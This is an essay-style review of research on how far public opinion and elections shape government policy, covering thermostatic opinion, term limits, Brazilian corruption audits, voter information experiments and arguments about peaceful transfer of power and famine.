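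Soroka and Wlezien first found this pattern in the United States, Britain and Canada, mainly on issues the public considers important. In *Political Institutions and the Opinion–Policy Link* (2012), they extended the test to 17 countries, using surveys from 1985, 1990, 1996 and 2006. Respondents said how strongly they favoured or opposed cuts in government spending, and the researchers turned the answers into a score from −100 (everyone strongly favours cuts) to +100 (everyone strongly opposes them).

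When a country's score was 10 points higher, its government's spending grew about 0.7 percentage points faster the next year. Allowing for economic growth reduced this to 0.6 points, and also allowing for public debt reduced it to 0.4, which is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. The public also responded to spending. Each extra 1 per cent of national income that the government spent lowered the score by about 0.75 points, after allowing for unemployment and for how much people thought government should do in general.

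These estimates give a rough idea of how long a gap takes to close. In a country that spends 40 per cent of national income and where the demand score is 10 points above its usual level, spending grows 0.6 percentage points faster and ends the year 0.24 per cent of national income higher. Demand falls 0.75 points for each extra 1 per cent of national income spent, so it drops by only 0.18 points. At that rate, half the gap would remain after nearly forty years. In countries where the central government raises most of the revenue, the public's response was about three times as strong, which cuts that time to about twelve years. In the most federal countries the response was close to zero, probably because people can't easily tell which level of government has done what. These figures combine separate equations with few observations, so they are too rough to separate ten years from twenty,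 but they suggest decades or something close to it.

Wlezien and Soroka also compared the score in 1996 with the growth in spending over the next ten years and found no visible relationship (a correlation of 0.04). This is only weak evidence against the theory. Small yearly responses should add up, but by the yearly estimates, 10 extra points of support in 1996 would have added only 5 or 6 per cent to spending by 2006. A comparison of so few countries could easily miss a difference of that size, because budgets grow at different rates for many other reasons.

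The researchers had also expected political institutions to affect how far governments respond to public opinion. Governments did seem less responsive where the executive dominated the legislature and where there were more parties, but this result appeared only when both factors were in the same equation, with 28 observations from 13 countries. The result needs to be tested with more data.

The public may be reacting to which party holds power rather than to policy itself. In *Beyond the Thermostat*, Coggins, Stimson and colleagues (2018) built 66 measures of opinion on particular policies and found that the thermostat works where the parties regularly take opposing positions. It fails on issues that don't divide the parties, and on those where opinion has undergone a lasting shift. In a later book, *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues explain that on partisan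 issues people can infer the direction of policy from which party holds the White House. This makes the thermostat more plausible, because voters need to know so little. It also makes the thermostat less precise, since the public might turn against a president who had promised a great deal and passed very little.

### Eighty years in the American states

The American states allow a better test because there are fifty of them with long records. Caughey and Warshaw (2017), in *Policy Preferences and Policy Change*, scored how liberal each state's public and policies were from 1936 to 2014, treating economic and social issues separately. The more liberal a state's public was, the more its policies later moved in a liberal direction, especially on social issues. Policy has become more responsive over time, and its responsiveness doesn't seem to depend on campaign finance rules or on whether citizens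 can vote directly on laws.

But policy moves slowly. Caughey and Warshaw found that large shifts in policy come from many small ones that build up over the years. If a state closed 5 per cent of the remaining gap between opinion and policy each year (an invented figure), it would take about 14 years to close half of the original gap and about 45 to close 90 per cent.

Because policy responds slowly to public opinion, it can differ from what most people want at any given moment. In 2012 Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared policy with majority opinion on 39 issues across the US states, including abortion, health care and law enforcement. Few surveys question enough people in every state, so they estimated each state's opinion from national surveys and its demographics. States where a policy had more support were much more likely to have it, but policy matched majority opinion only about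 half the time.

Both findings can hold at once. Suppose that support for a policy is spread evenly across states from 30 to 80 per cent, and that each state adopts the policy once support reaches 70 per cent. Adoption then follows opinion perfectly, because every state with the policy has higher support than every state without it. But the two fifths of states where support is between 50 and 70 per cent lack a policy that most of their people want. If support rises by one point a year, each state adopts the policy twenty years after support reaches 50 per cent.

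Policy can also fail to match majority opinion because governments respond too strongly to voters. Lax and Phillips found that policy was more polarised than the voters, because states overreacted to their voters' general ideology and party. For example, a state where 55 per cent of people are conservative might have liberal majorities on four issues out of ten. If it adopts the conservative policy on all ten, it will go against the majority on those four.

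The half-and-half figure is probably somewhat too harsh. It counts a majority of 51 per cent the same as one of 80 per cent, and when opinion is almost evenly split, a small error in the estimate can put the majority on the wrong side. Survey wording can also affect the estimate. Matsusaka (2024) avoids these problems by using laws that opponents forced to a referendum, where constituents voted on the same law as their legislators. These laws may not be typical, because someone cared enough to challenge them.

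The evidence from Europe is more favourable. Anne Rasmussen, Stefanie Reher and Dimiter Toshkov compared opinion and policy on specific issues in 31 European democracies and found a strong link and substantial congruence between the two. Like Wlezien and Soroka, they expected institutions to matter, but they found very little evidence that they do. Differences in the issues and questions studied could account for much of the contrast with the American states, so it would be rash to conclude that European governments are more responsive. Recently, researchers have focused more on when governments respond than on whether they do. Bohmelt and Ezrow (2026), in *Intra government democracy and policy responsiveness to public opinion*, examine whether responsiveness depends on how democratically the governing parties run themselves. They describe many earlier studies as optimistic and list Achen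 and Bartels among the exceptions.

### Do voters move politicians or replace them?

In 2004 David Lee, Enrico Moretti and Matthew Butler tested whether politicians move towards the voters when they face a stronger opponent. They studied the House of Representatives from 1946 to 1995, scoring each member's voting record from 0 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal) using ratings by Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal pressure group. They then compared districts that a Democrat had narrowly won with those that a Democrat had narrowly lost. Chance largely decides who wins a very close race, so the two sets of districts should be alike in other ways.

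A narrow win gives a party an advantage the next time, partly because it now has the incumbent. In these data, it raised the chance of a Democratic win at the following election by 48 percentage points. If a stronger opposing party pulls politicians towards its side, Republicans in these districts should have become more liberal, and Democrats, facing a weaker threat, should have felt freer to be liberal too. Lee, Moretti and Butler tested this using the gap between Democrats and Republicans who had barely won, which was 47.6 points on the scale. If members voted their party's way whatever the opposition, a narrow Democratic win should raise the district's score after the next election by 0.48 × 47.6, or about 23 points. The actual rise was about 21. The researchers therefore found no sign that voters had pulled sitting politicians towards them, and concluded that voters elect policies more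 than they affect them.

This is very different from Downs's model, in which both parties offer what the median voter wants. A district whose median voter would score 50 gets a member who scores about 26 or about 74, if the two candidates are equally far from that voter. Voters still have a good deal of influence, because 26 and 74 are far apart. Their choices can also make national policy respond to opinion without any politician changing position. If opinion shifts enough for Democrats to gain a tenth of the seats, the average score in the House rises by almost 5 points. So policy can follow public opinion over time even while most districts have a representative far from their median voter.

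Caughey and Warshaw's results from the states seem to conflict with this. Party control of government explained only a fraction of the states' response to opinion, and they infer that much of the response comes from sitting officials who adapt. The two findings may be compatible, because Lee, Moretti and Butler measured how members react when one party becomes stronger in their own district. Their method would miss a shift that both parties made together, such as dropping a policy after the whole country turned against it. Caughey and Warshaw's inference also has a weakness, since a party can keep control while its officeholders change.

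Matsusaka (2025) compared legislators' votes on particular laws with their constituents' votes in referendums on the same laws. The results generally fitted theories in which voters pick legislators who share their ideology, and gave little support to theories based on re-election incentives.

### Voters who follow their leaders

The discussion so far has treated opinion as coming first and policy second. Holmberg (1997) complains in *Dynamic Opinion Representation* that researchers usually ask how opinion affects policy, not how policy or the views of elites affect opinion. The political scientist Gabriel Lenz took up the neglected question in his 2012 book *Follow the Leader?*, using repeated survey interviews with the same people.

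In the 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their Social Security (public pension) contributions in the stock market. By the end of the campaign, people who agreed with the idea were more likely to back him. Lenz looked at what the same people had thought earlier and found that few had switched to Bush because they liked his plan. More often, people who already supported him learned his position and adopted it. Lenz found the same pattern on other issues, although voters did judge politicians on performance, such as the state of the economy.

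Experiments and real party reversals support him. David Broockman and Daniel Butler worked with American state legislators to send constituents letters stating the legislators' positions, with the content assigned at random. Constituents often moved towards their legislator's view even when the letter barely argued for it, and those who had disagreed didn't think less of the legislator. In Denmark, Rune Slothuus and Martin Bisgaard happened to be surveying the same people repeatedly when political parties suddenly reversed position on two major welfare issues. The parties' supporters changed their opinions quickly and substantially, even when this meant abandoning their earlier views.

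This makes it risky to treat a match between opinion and policy as proof of control. A legislator might intend to vote for a road toll whatever happens, in a district where 45 per cent of people favour it. Suppose that when the legislator announces this, support rises to 60 per cent among the 55 per cent of constituents who back the legislator and stays at 45 per cent among everyone else. About 53 per cent of the district now favours the toll. A researcher who compares the vote with opinion will record a legislator who did what the majority wanted, though the constituents had no effect on the vote.

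### Telling the two directions apart

The usual remedy is to look at timing. If opinion in one year predicts policy in the next, policy can't have caused that opinion. Caughey and Warshaw used this approach. Soroka and Wlezien found little sign that future changes in policy predict present changes in opinion, as they would if politicians regularly prepared the public for upcoming changes. Timing rules out the simplest kind of reverse causation, but it isn't conclusive. A governor might campaign for a law in the first year, win over supporters in the second and sign it in the third. Opinion would then move before policy even though the governor caused both changes.

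The thermostat provides a better test. When a government spends more, public demand for further spending falls, whereas it would rise if people mainly took their views from those in power. This doesn't contradict Lenz, because supporters and opponents can cancel out. Suppose that 40 per cent of people back the president's party, 40 per cent back the other party and 20 per cent back neither. The president proposes more spending, and support for it rises by 10 points in the president's party and falls by 10 points in the other. If it also falls by 10 points among the unattached, because they now see less need for it, the national figure drops by 2 points. Most of the individual movement comes from following or opposing a leader, but the unattached account for all of the net change. National opinion may therefore be less open to manipulation than most of the people who hold it, at least while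 the parties disagree. When both parties take the same side, their followers move in the same direction and no longer cancel out.

Experiments can show which way the influence runs in a particular case. Before a special session of the New Mexico legislature in 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed more than 10,000 residents about the governor's spending proposals and gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted. Because the choice was random, the difference can't be explained by politicians shaping public opinion, so sitting politicians evidently do sometimes adjust their votes to match it. However, the study covered a single session in one state, and the legislators may have had no strong view on the question and no other way of knowing what people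 thought.

A larger trial was less encouraging. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter offered 2,346 American legislators figures on their constituents' opinions. Only 11 per cent looked at them, and those who did were no better afterwards at judging what their constituents wanted. Poor information may be one reason policy responds so slowly and roughly to public opinion.

Even where opinion clearly moves first, elections may not be why officials follow it. Enns notes that authoritarian regimes also take public opinion into account, presumably because unrest threatens them. To credit elections, we need to know whether officials act differently when voters can remove them.

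## Do politicians behave differently when voters can remove them?

Term limits let researchers isolate the effect of facing voters by comparing officials who do the same job but differ in whether they can run again. A governor in a final term has the same powers as before but can't be reelected. If the threat of being voted out improves governors' performance, they should do worse in that last term.

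This comparison probably understates the effect. Voters may have removed the worst governors before they could reach a second term, which would hide a fall in effort. Some officials in their last term also hope to win a different office, so they still have reason to please voters.

### Governors who cannot run again

Besley and Case (1995), in *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices*, studied American governors from 1950 to 1986. Taxes and spending per person were higher under governors who could not run again, but only if they were Democrats. In an earlier version, they also found that term limits affected minimum wages and workers' compensation rules. The Democratic party seemed to lose votes after one of its governors had served a final term, so voters may have punished the party for the conduct of a governor they could no longer vote out.

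In 2003 Besley and Case repeated the analysis with data up to the mid-1990s and found that the effect had gradually disappeared. *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose, 2011) offers a convincing explanation. In the early postwar years, most governors with a term limit could serve only one term, but fourteen states later raised the limit to two. So the governors who couldn't run again were at first mostly in their first term, and later mostly people who had already won re-election.

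Alt and colleagues compared governors in those fourteen states between 1950 and 2000. They adjusted for each state's usual level and trend, national changes in each year, and factors such as income and party control. First-term governors who can run again have won as many elections as first-term governors who can't, so a difference between them should come from the incentive to seek re-election. First-term and second-term governors who can't run again both lack that incentive, so a difference between them should come from ability or experience. The table compares each type with first-term governors who could not run again.

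| | Spending per person | Taxes per person | State's borrowing cost | Economic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First term, can run again (incentive) | 4.8% lower | 3.9% lower | 0.06 points lower | 0.66 points higher |
| Second term, cannot run again (ability and experience) | 4.1% lower | 3.0% lower | 0.07 points lower | 0.45 points higher (not significant) |

The two effects are about the same size, which explains why Besley and Case's result faded. When all governors who couldn't run again were in their first term, they spent 4.8 per cent more than those who could. Once they were in their second term, they spent only 0.7 per cent more (4.8 minus 4.1), because their greater ability and experience made up for most of the lost incentive. Elections still affected governors as much as before, but a comparison that combined both kinds of last term could no longer detect the effect.

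The growth figure is surprisingly large, at about a quarter of these states' average growth, because governors have limited power over a state's economy. When Alt and colleagues compared states that had a two-term limit throughout with states that had none, they found no clear difference in growth or spending between second-term governors who could run again and those who couldn't. They still found that taxes were about 3 per cent higher, and borrowing costs were also higher, under governors who couldn't run again. The effect on taxes and borrowing costs is therefore more believable than the effect on growth.

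The evidence for selection is also less direct than the evidence for sanctioning. A governor can't gain a second term's experience without winning re-election, so Alt and colleagues cannot separate the effect of voters choosing well from the effect of practice. They found that growth was about 0.7 points higher under first-term governors who went on to win than under those who lost or withdrew. That might mean voters recognise competence, but Wolfers's work on oil prices suggests some of these winners were just lucky.

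### Does facing re-election improve policy?

Alt and colleagues count low taxes and spending as good performance because they assume that hard-working officials provide the same services for less, and because voters tend to punish governors for rapid increases in either. Low taxes and spending are therefore a reasonable measure of whether officials do what voters reward, but a weaker measure of good government, because a governor can also reduce spending by cutting services such as libraries.

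In other settings, facing voters leads officials to spend more. *Fiscal Policy and Politicians' Term Length* (Cipullo, Franzoni and Klarin, 2025) studied American states that switched from two-year to four-year terms for governors at different times between 1937 and 2008. The longer terms reduced both spending and revenue, so governors spent more when they faced voters more often. Dalle Nogare and Hessami (2014) studied 106 large Italian municipalities and found that spending was generally higher when the mayor could run again, as was spending on pork (projects that benefit particular local groups).

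The chance of re-election also affects policies that most voters rarely think about. List and Sturm found that it strongly affected governors' environmental policies between 1960 and 2000. They explain this with a model in which politicians use a secondary issue to attract extra votes. In *Party Politics, Governors, and Economic Policy* (2013), Fredriksson, Wang and Warren found that Democratic governors who could run again raised income taxes compared with similar Republicans, so the chance of re-election doesn't push both parties towards the same policy.

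Together, these studies are good evidence that facing re-election changes policy, but how it changes depends on which voters an official needs. A mayor who builds a sports hall to win over one neighbourhood is responding to voters, though most of the town might have preferred lower taxes.

### Stolen money in Brazil

Theft is a better test because few voters want more of it. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) uses two changes in Brazil. A 1997 constitutional amendment allowed mayors to run for a second consecutive term. In 2003 the federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money since 2001.

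Ferraz and Finan read the audit reports on 476 municipalities. They counted money as corrupt if officials diverted it, paid more than the market price, or rigged the bidding for a contract whose goods never arrived. In the town of Itapetinga, for example, officials published each call for bids to supply school lunches only an hour before the deadline, and the only firm to respond in time belonged to the mayor's brother.

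Corruption accounted for 7.4 per cent of audited money under second-term mayors, who couldn't run again, and 5.5 per cent under first-term mayors, who could. After allowing for differences among the mayors and their towns, Ferraz and Finan found that first-term mayors stole 27 per cent less. That came to about $55,000 per town, out of an average of about $2 million in federal money. The prospect of re-election therefore prevented only about a quarter of the theft.

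The lottery randomized which towns the auditors visited, but not which mayors were in their second term. Second-term mayors might steal more because clever politicians are better both at winning elections and at stealing, or because they have had longer to learn how. Ferraz and Finan made several comparisons to rule out these explanations.

- To allow for political skill, they compared second-term mayors with first-term mayors who went on to win re-election. The gap remained.
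- To allow for learning, they compared second-term mayors with first-term mayors who had spent as long in politics. The gap remained.
- To allow for differences between towns, they compared places where the incumbent had barely won in 2000 with places where the incumbent had barely lost. The gap remained here too.

None of these comparisons is perfect. A mayor who barely wins a first election and later wins a second may differ from one who wins the first easily and barely wins the second. But a difference between the mayors could explain the result without re-election incentives only if it appeared in all three comparisons.

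The effect was also much larger in towns with no local media, where re-election incentives reduced corruption by 9 percentage points. In towns with local media or a public prosecutor, first-term and second-term mayors differed little. This is somewhat puzzling, because voters need information to punish a corrupt mayor. One explanation is that journalists and prosecutors restrain all mayors, including those who can't run again, so elections matter most where nobody else is watching. In a small town, people can also see for themselves that a school has no roof. But only about 80 of the 476 municipalities had no local media, so the 9-point figure is uncertain.

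Political parties could discipline mayors in their last term, as Barro suggested, by later rewarding those who behave well, but only if politicians care about their party. *The Incumbency Curse*, Klasnja and Titiunik's study of all Brazilian mayoral elections from 1996 to 2012, found that a party that won the mayor's office lost heavily at later elections. They attribute this to term limits combined with weak parties, which leave a mayor in a last term with little reason to protect the party's reputation.

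### Effort and ideology in state legislatures

State legislatures are a hard test of electoral control because most Americans pay little attention to their state legislators. LegBranch's blog post *How do electoral incentives affect legislator behavior* quotes Achen and Bartels's judgement that election outcomes are "essentially random choices among the available parties". If legislators see elections that way, losing the chance to run again shouldn't change how hard they work.

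Alexander Fouirnaies and Andrew Hall tested whether legislators behave differently when they cannot run again, using data on about 6,200 legislators and 780,000 bills in fourteen states with term limits of at least three terms. Because each legislator served several terms, they could compare the same person before and during the final term, then subtract the change among colleagues who could still run. This removes the effect of fixed differences in talent or honesty, which earlier research failed to do, and that was its main weakness.

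Legislators did less in their final term. They missed about 12.7 per cent of votes instead of 10 per cent, introduced about 6 per cent fewer bills, and took on about 8 per cent less committee work. The drop was larger where the law barred them for life than where they could return after sitting out a term, and larger in better-paid legislatures. Both patterns fit the sanctioning model. Fouirnaies and Hall found a larger drop when they compared these legislators with those in New York and Texas, which have no term limits.

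These are modest changes in things that are easy to count. A legislator who introduces fewer bills might be spending the time on constituents' problems, and parties may give committee seats to members who need to impress voters. But it is hard to explain missing more votes as better service.

Fouirnaies and Hall found no sign that Republican or Democratic legislators became systematically more extreme or more moderate in how they voted during their last term. On interest-group ratings, which run from 0 to 100, most estimated changes were smaller than one point. This agrees with Lee, Moretti and Butler's finding that voters in U.S. House elections choose between candidates' positions more than they change them. Individual legislators may have drifted in different directions and cancelled each other out, so the result rules out only a general shift.

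Legislators work harder even for voters who aren't watching, which makes sense if they believe someone else would tell those voters about their record. Opponents search attendance records for material to use against them, and parties and interest groups notice who does the committee work.

Term limits can also help voters in theory. *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability* (Smart and Sturm, 2008) shows that when term limits make office worth less, politicians have less reason to hide what they are like. Bad ones then reveal themselves in their first term, and voters can remove them. Sanctioning again conflicts with selection, because if a threat is strong enough to make every dishonest mayor behave honestly, voters can't tell which mayors to keep.

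### Do voters act on news of corruption?

Ferraz and Finan had also used the Brazilian audits to study voters. Their 2008 paper, *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, compared towns that auditors visited before the 2004 elections with towns that they visited afterwards and found equally corrupt. Voters in the first group could learn about the findings before voting. The lottery decided the timing, so the two groups should otherwise have been alike.

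In the 2006 version of the paper, Ferraz and Finan estimated that the audits cut a mayor's chance of re-election by about 20 per cent, and by more in towns with a radio station. About 40 per cent of mayors in Brazil had won re-election since the law first allowed it, so a 20 per cent cut would lower that rate to about 32 per cent.

Field experiments have mostly failed to find such an effect. The usual worry about research on voter information is that journals publish only striking results. To avoid this, Dunning, Grossman and colleagues (2019), in *Voter information campaigns and political accountability*, coordinated seven trials in six countries and fixed the analysis in advance. Each trial gave randomly chosen voters information about how their politicians had performed. In Uganda, for instance, researchers texted voters about the quality of local government.

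The pooled results showed almost no effect on how people voted. EGAP's *Metaketa I*, a summary from the research network that organised the trials, reports that neither good news nor bad news changed support for the incumbent by an amount distinguishable from zero. Separating the two kinds of news matters because opposite effects could have cancelled out in a combined average.

Incerti's *Corruption Information and Vote Share* (2020) combined many experiments on how news of corruption affects voting. On average, the news did not reduce a candidate's vote share in field experiments, where people cast real votes, but reduced it by about 32 percentage points in survey experiments, where people said how they would vote.

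Incerti thinks both figures may mislead. Some of the field experiments delivered information weakly or failed to reach many of the people they targeted. In a survey, people may give the answer that makes them look good. They can also reject a corrupt candidate without giving up a preferred party or a promised road, as a real voter might have to.

### Why the audits and the trials disagree

The Brazilian result is closer to the field experiments than it looks, because a small change in vote share can cause a larger change in the chance of winning. As an invented example, suppose that 40 of every 100 mayors would be re-elected, 8 of them by less than 5 points. If bad publicity made 2.5 voters in every 100 switch sides, every mayor's lead would shrink by 5 points. Those 8 mayors would lose, and the number re-elected would fall to 32.

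How people received the news probably matters as well. In Brazil, official auditors produced the findings, radio stations could broadcast them to a whole town, and opponents could campaign on them, in some cases for more than a year before the vote. In a typical trial, researchers gave some voters a leaflet or message shortly before an election, leaving little time for neighbours to discuss it or challengers to use it. Research in Mexico supports this explanation. Horacio Larreguy and colleagues found that support for incumbents fell when local media revealed that mayors had misused money, whereas the trial there found the opposite.

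The effect of the information in that trial also depended on what voters already believed. EGAP's *The Effect of Incumbent Malfeasance Revelations* reports that the information did not change voters' average view of how much money the ruling party misused, because they already had a low and fairly accurate opinion of the party. It raised the incumbent party's vote by 3 points, with support rising where the reports were better than people had feared. If a voter assumes that the mayor wastes 40 per cent of a fund, a report that the true figure is 25 per cent is good news. EGAP adds that unsurprising reports reduced turnout, while very good or very bad ones increased it.

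Voters with such low expectations may have taken corruption into account long before the leaflet arrived. If so, a trial can't detect the punishment because it has already happened.

Voters also need someone better to vote for. EGAP's *Corruption in Mexico* describes a 2009 experiment in twelve municipalities, in which researchers gave some precincts information about corruption. The incumbent's party lost votes, but so did its challengers, and fewer people voted. One reason may be that voters who learn about one politician's corruption conclude that any replacement would be corrupt too. In the selection model, they would then gain nothing by switching.

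Dunning and colleagues' results are strong evidence that leaflets and text messages sent shortly before a vote don't change much. They are weaker evidence that voters never punish corruption, and the first-term mayors in Brazil behaved as though voters might.

Voters may not be the main reason that audits work. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption*, a follow-up on the Brazilian programme, found that audits reduced later corruption by about R$567,000 a year per municipality. In its model, most of this reduction comes from fear of consequences other than losing an election, such as prosecution. Audit reports go to prosecutors as well as to the press.

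### Does replacing the government help?

Control by selection requires that a new government be better than the one it replaces, at least on average. *Electoral Turnovers* (Marx, Pons and Rollet, 2025) tests whether countries do better after voters replace their government, using all presidential and parliamentary elections worldwide between 1946 and 2018. Countries that replace their governments differ in many ways from those that don't, so the paper compares countries where the incumbent narrowly lost with countries where the incumbent narrowly won.

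Marx and colleagues found that replacing the government improved several measures of a country's performance. In a 2022 version of the paper, Pons and colleagues reported that new leaders changed policy more, governance improved, and people thought there was less corruption. These gains didn't come from differences in the challengers' personal characteristics.

This result complicates both sides of the argument about voters. The comparison works only because the outcome of a very close election is essentially random, as Achen and Bartels describe, so the gains don't depend on voters having judged correctly. But if countries do better when the incumbent loses such an election, random results can still be useful because they regularly remove people from power.

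The result seems to conflict with Alt and colleagues' finding that second-term governors do better than first-term ones. The two may be compatible. Many second-term governors won reelection easily, perhaps because they were good at the job, and leaders who barely survive are less likely to be good. Marx and colleagues' design therefore provides little evidence on whether countries gain by removing a popular government.

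Some of the measured gain could come from narrow winners doing badly, since a leader who nearly lost may struggle to pass laws. People may also expect less corruption from a new government before it has done anything, though such expectations would not so easily explain better growth or health.

Pons and colleagues think newly elected leaders work harder because they still have a reputation to build. If so, the gain is a form of sanctioning, even though it follows a change of government. New leaders may also drop policies that had stopped working, which doesn't require fear of voters. If that explained the whole gain, replacing governments by lottery every few years would work as well as holding elections. But a leader whom a lottery could remove regardless of results would have no more reason to work hard than a governor in a last term.

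## What do elections secure even when voters judge badly?

If Achen and Bartels are right, an election between evenly matched parties is close to a coin toss. That is a poor way to control a government, but it may still be much better than having no way to change the government. Achen and Bartels agree, and they don't want to abolish elections.

### What the realists grant

Achen and Bartels point out that an election gives a country a widely accepted answer to who rules. George W. Bush took office without significant protest in 2001, although a five-to-four Supreme Court decision had settled the near-tie in Florida. Acceptance can fail, as it did in January 2021 when a crowd stormed the Capitol to stop Congress from certifying Donald Trump's defeat, though Trump still left office two weeks later.

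Governing parties lose office sooner or later, perhaps because of a drought or a badly timed recession. Voters seem more likely to reject a party the longer it has governed, so no group stays in power for good. Losers who expect another turn have less reason to take to the streets, and winners who expect to lose have some reason to tolerate opposition. Achen and Bartels add that taking part in politics may make people better citizens, though they say research on this is scant.

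Politicians who want to be re-elected also avoid openly doing what nearly everyone thinks wrong. Achen and Bartels write that no president will strangle a kitten on the White House lawn in front of the cameras. Michael Bilandic lost his job as mayor of Chicago in 1979 after the city failed to clear the snow. Achen and Bartels think voters can hold politicians to account when the cause is clear, the outcome is obvious and most people judge it the same way. They call this a "modest victory" because national governments rarely deal with anything so simple.

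Elections may secure more than they seem to. Even voters who judge badly would usually vote out a government that let a million people starve or shot demonstrators in the street. Elections may do much of their good by deterring conduct so bad that elected governments hardly ever consider it.

### Taking turns instead of fighting

The political scientist Adam Przeworski goes further, arguing that elections would be worth defending even if they did nothing except settle who governs without bloodshed. In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, he asks what would happen if a coin toss decided whether a government stayed in office. The government would have no electoral reason to behave well, but the losers might still prefer to wait for the next toss rather than fight.

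Suppose two parties share benefits worth 100 in each term. The party in office gets 70, the other gets 30, and a fair coin toss decides who governs next. Each party values a benefit one term away at 80 per cent of the same benefit now, so a fixed benefit in every later term is worth four times that benefit now. A party that has just lost gets 30 now and can expect an average of 50 in each later term, which is worth 230 in total (30 + 4 × 50). If it fights, it has an even chance of getting 100 in every term, worth 500, or nothing, and it loses 60 from the fighting either way. Fighting is therefore worth 190 (half of 500, minus 60), so the party accepts defeat. If it had no chance of returning to office, accepting defeat would be worth only 150 (30 + 4 × 30), and it would fight.

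The winner has a similar reason to toss the coin again, because keeping to the rules is worth 270 to it and refusing is worth 190 if the other side then fights.

Przeworski argues that the two sides can't safely replace the coin toss by agreeing on a permanent division that reflects their strength, because no agreement can foresee everything. Whoever ruled would decide the matters it left open, and could use them to weaken the other side until the agreement meant nothing. Taking turns in power prevents this.

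Unlike a coin toss, a vote also shows roughly how many people would stand on each side in a fight, which dictators need secret police to find out. Przeworski admits that this information matters less now that winning a war depends more on professional soldiers and equipment than on numbers.

Elections don't keep the peace everywhere. By Przeworski's figures, a democracy with an income per person below $1,000 (in 1985 dollars) had an expected life of about eight years, while none had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1976, at $6,055. Democracies were also more likely to fall when one party held over two thirds of legislative seats, and lasted longest when the head of government changed more than once every five years. His theory predicts this pattern, but a country that is already stable may also find it easier to change leaders. In his slides *Democracy*, Przeworski (2024)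 counts 555 changes of power through elections since the Second World War and 320 through coups.

Some places have managed peaceful succession without real competition. The political scientist John Mueller, whom Achen and Bartels cite, called elections "useful, but not essential" and gave Mexico and British Hong Kong as examples. In Mexico one party held the presidency from 1929 to 2000, yet from 1934 each president left after a single six-year term. But only people inside that party could expect a turn in power, and Hong Kong's governors answered to an elected government in London.

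### How long can a disastrous government last?

Suppose a disastrous government takes office in a country with an election every four years, and voters are so bad at judging it that each election has only a 50 per cent chance of removing it. The government will last two terms on average, or eight years. Its chance of surviving four elections is 1 in 16, or about 6 per cent.

Without elections, a ruler has no set date on which they must risk losing power. Unelected rulers do fall to coups, revolts and illness, but nothing limits how long they stay. Muammar Gaddafi ruled Libya for 42 years and Kim Il Sung ruled North Korea for 46.

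Voters may have less than an even chance of removing a disastrous government. Przeworski reports that presidents who can and do stand again win two times out of three. At those odds, the disastrous government would last 12 years on average and survive four elections about 20 per cent of the time, unless a term limit ended its rule first.

The coin toss would remove good governments just as fast, so an excellent one would also last eight years on average. Random removal doesn't even reduce the total time a country spends under bad rulers. If one new government in ten is disastrous and chance alone decides how long each one lasts, disastrous governments will rule for about a tenth of the time, the same as if every government lasted forty years. But the bad stretches would be shorter. Over forty years, about four countries in ten would have a disastrous government at some point, for about nine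 years on average, instead of one country in ten having forty bad years in a row.

Coin-toss elections therefore help only if one long stretch of bad rule does more harm than several short ones. This is probably true of most misrule, because a ruler with forty years can replace every judge, jail every rival and ruin the schooling of a whole generation. It is less true of a government that does its worst in a single term, for example by starting a war.

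Voters who do slightly better than a coin toss reduce the time spent under disastrous governments. If they remove disastrous governments at 60 per cent of elections and other governments at 40 per cent, disastrous governments last about 6.7 years on average and others last 10. Disastrous governments then rule for about 7 per cent of the time instead of 10 per cent.

### Keeping rulers from entrenching themselves

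The example assumes that the government will keep tossing the coin, but a ruler who expects to lose has reason to rig the toss or stop holding it. In *The Power of the Multitude* (2018), the political theorist Samuel Bagg argues that elections are valuable mainly because they make this harder. He grants that most voters know little about policy, and he is unconvinced by attempts to prove that crowds are wise. He also sets aside the idea that citizens have a right to a say for its own sake. His concern is "state capture", in which a faction uses state power for its own ends at everyone else's expense.

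Elected governments try to entrench themselves too, for instance by drawing electoral districts that favour their own party. But they know their opponents may win the next election and use the same methods against them. They also face an organised, legal opposition that can coordinate resistance, and some judges, officials and journalists who believe in the rules for their own sake.

Bagg compares this with a proposal by the philosopher Daniel Bell, who defends an improved version of the Chinese system in which leaders rise by merit instead of winning elections. Bell would add a freer press and independent checks on power. Bagg replies that people disagree about what political merit is, so those at the top could promote their allies on supposed merit and slowly take over the bodies meant to check them. Bell concedes that his system relies on leaders restraining themselves, and hopes better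 moral education would teach them to do so.

Jason Brennan, another philosopher, suggests giving the vote only to people who can show political knowledge. Bagg thinks incumbents would soon control the test. Suppose the governing party leads by 51 to 49 and introduces a test that 80 per cent of its supporters and 70 per cent of its opponents would pass. Its lead among the remaining voters grows to 54 to 46, and it can write the next test with less fear of losing an election.

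Bagg's argument holds even if voters are incompetent, as long as the government can't be sure how they will vote and can't easily control them. A lottery could also be unpredictable, but someone would have to run it, and one draw is easier to rig than millions of votes that rival parties watch being counted.

Bagg's claim that unelected systems run a much greater risk of tyranny rests more on reasoning about incentives than on measurement. Singapore is a difficult case for him because the same party has governed it since 1959, yet it is neither poor nor notably corrupt. He does cite scholars who think its system is already decaying. Bagg also admits that voters and politicians care less about the rules when they are deeply divided.

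### Famine

If elections limit how bad a government can get, elected governments should have fewer extreme disasters. Famine is the best-known test. The economist Amartya Sen wrote in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine had ever taken place in a functioning democracy. He argued that famines rarely affect more than 5 or 10 per cent of a population, so a government can prevent one fairly cheaply by giving those people work or money to buy food. A government that faces elections, opposition parties and a free press has a strong reason to do so.

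Sen mainly compared India and China. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed two to three million people under British rule, but India has had no famine on that scale since independence in 1947, despite poverty and failed harvests. China's famine of 1958–61 killed perhaps 30 million people, and the government kept the policies behind it for about three years, with no opposition or free press to expose them.

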